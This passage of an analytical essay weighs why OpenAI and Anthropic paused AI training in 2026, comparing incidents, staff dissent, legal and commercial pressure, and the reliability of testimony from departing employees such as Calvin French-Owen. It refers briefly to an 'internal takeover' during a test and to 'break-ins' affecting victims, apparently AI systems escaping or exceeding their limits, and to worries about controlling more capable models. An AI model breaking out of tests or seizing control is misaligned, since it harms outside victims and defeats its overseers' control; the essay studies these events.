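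This comparison can rule out some public acts as causes, but not private objections. An employee may argue for months before resigning, and only the resignation has a public date. The people who read the alarming transcripts and test results may also be the ones who demanded a pause. In that case, the incidents and the dissent would together have caused the pause. OpenAI could clarify this by publishing who first proposed each pause and what evidence they gave.

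Formal legal action came too late to explain the first pauses. Alabama's subpoena arrived in the last week of August, after OpenAI had announced its two-week pause. Other state attorneys general had asked OpenAI to keep its documents. The companies' lawyers must have expected lawsuits before then, so fear of liability may have contributed from the start. Legal pressure probably influenced what OpenAI wrote about the incident more than it influenced the decision to stop training.

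Commercial interest is harder to rule out because it could favour either choice. Nolan reported that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic at a valuation that might approach $2 trillion. A delay would cost them revenue, but another break-in might cost them more. OpenAI's conduct in July is consistent with concern about publicity. It restarted tests two days after an internal takeover that outsiders didn't know about, but stopped them for weeks after an attack that Hugging Face had announced. But the attack was also far more serious than the takeover, so it would have justified a stronger response even if OpenAI had been unconcerned about publicity.

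Anthropic's decision of 23 July is better evidence against a purely commercial explanation. The company stopped its tests before any of the victims knew about the break-ins, when it could have tried to keep the break-ins secret. Its actions in the spring also came before the scandal. In April it moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, and stopped developing most new features. But the spring measures were also good for business, because security protects valuable models from theft and faulty training tasks produce worse products. Anthropic published this history at the end of August, when it had a strong reason to emphasise its earlier caution.

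Commercial pressure probably explains how long the pauses lasted better than why they began. OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August, ten days after announcing the pause and two days after publishing its report on Hugging Face, it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. It also acknowledged that the pause "did not halt all research". Restarting once a fault is repaired may be sensible, but the most worried employees wanted to stop until researchers know how to control much more capable models.

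Incidents therefore explain when the companies stopped, but not why OpenAI's staff let the test continue in June. Culture and the rules about who could stop a test are more likely to have mattered then, because the people on call had an ambiguous warning and no obligation to stop. By 20 July the evidence was so strong that almost any responsible manager would have acted, whatever their temperament. This is consistent with the earlier numerical example of Ana and Ben, which implies that personal leanings should matter most in close cases.

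Anthropic's postponement of its next training run in November may be an exception. Amodei said no incident had prompted it, so his attitude to the risk may have influenced this decision more, although investors reacted well.

### Listening to people who leave

People who resign supply much of the public evidence about laboratory culture, which could make the companies look worse than they are. For example, a company might have 1,000 employees, of whom 100 are alarmed about safety. If five of the alarmed employees and one of the other 900 resigned and published essays, alarmed employees would have written five of the six essays despite being only a tenth of the staff.

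Calvin French-Owen is an exception because he wrote favourably about OpenAI after leaving. He worked there as an engineer for about a year, helped launch its programming tool Codex, and published his account in July 2025. He believed the people he met were trying to do the right thing, and that OpenAI took safety more seriously than its online critics thought. He wrote that many staff worked on safety, but that the company published too little of their work.

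French-Owen's account still supports some of the critics' observations. He saw more attention to practical dangers, such as hate speech, biological weapons and self-harm, than to theoretical ones, such as AI systems seeking power. Coxon similarly said that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed the largest stakes. French-Owen also described, with evident pride, a team that built and launched Codex in seven weeks. Robinson might have cited the same story as an example of the haste he objected to. Since one of these witnesses liked the company and two did not, their agreement about its speed and priorities is more convincing than any of their accounts alone.

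French-Owen's account also has limits. He built products and had founded a company, so he may have enjoyed a pace that a safety researcher would find alarming. He wrote a year before the break-ins, when OpenAI's models were less capable and a mistake in a test was less likely to harm anyone outside the company.

Those who stay have salaries and shares to lose, and some sign confidentiality agreements, so their silence creates a bias in the other direction. But not all the critics of 2026 had left. Hubinger and Marks kept their jobs, most of the July signatories were presumably still employed when they signed, and some of Axios's sources worked at the companies. The alarm therefore probably did not come only from a few disappointed former employees, but this testimony is not enough to estimate reliably how many colleagues agreed.

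Former employees are more reliable about what they saw than about how many people shared their views. Robinson was well placed to know whether staff had enough time to write a safety report. OpenAI could answer him by publishing how many days each of his 12 reports took and how often a finding delayed a launch.
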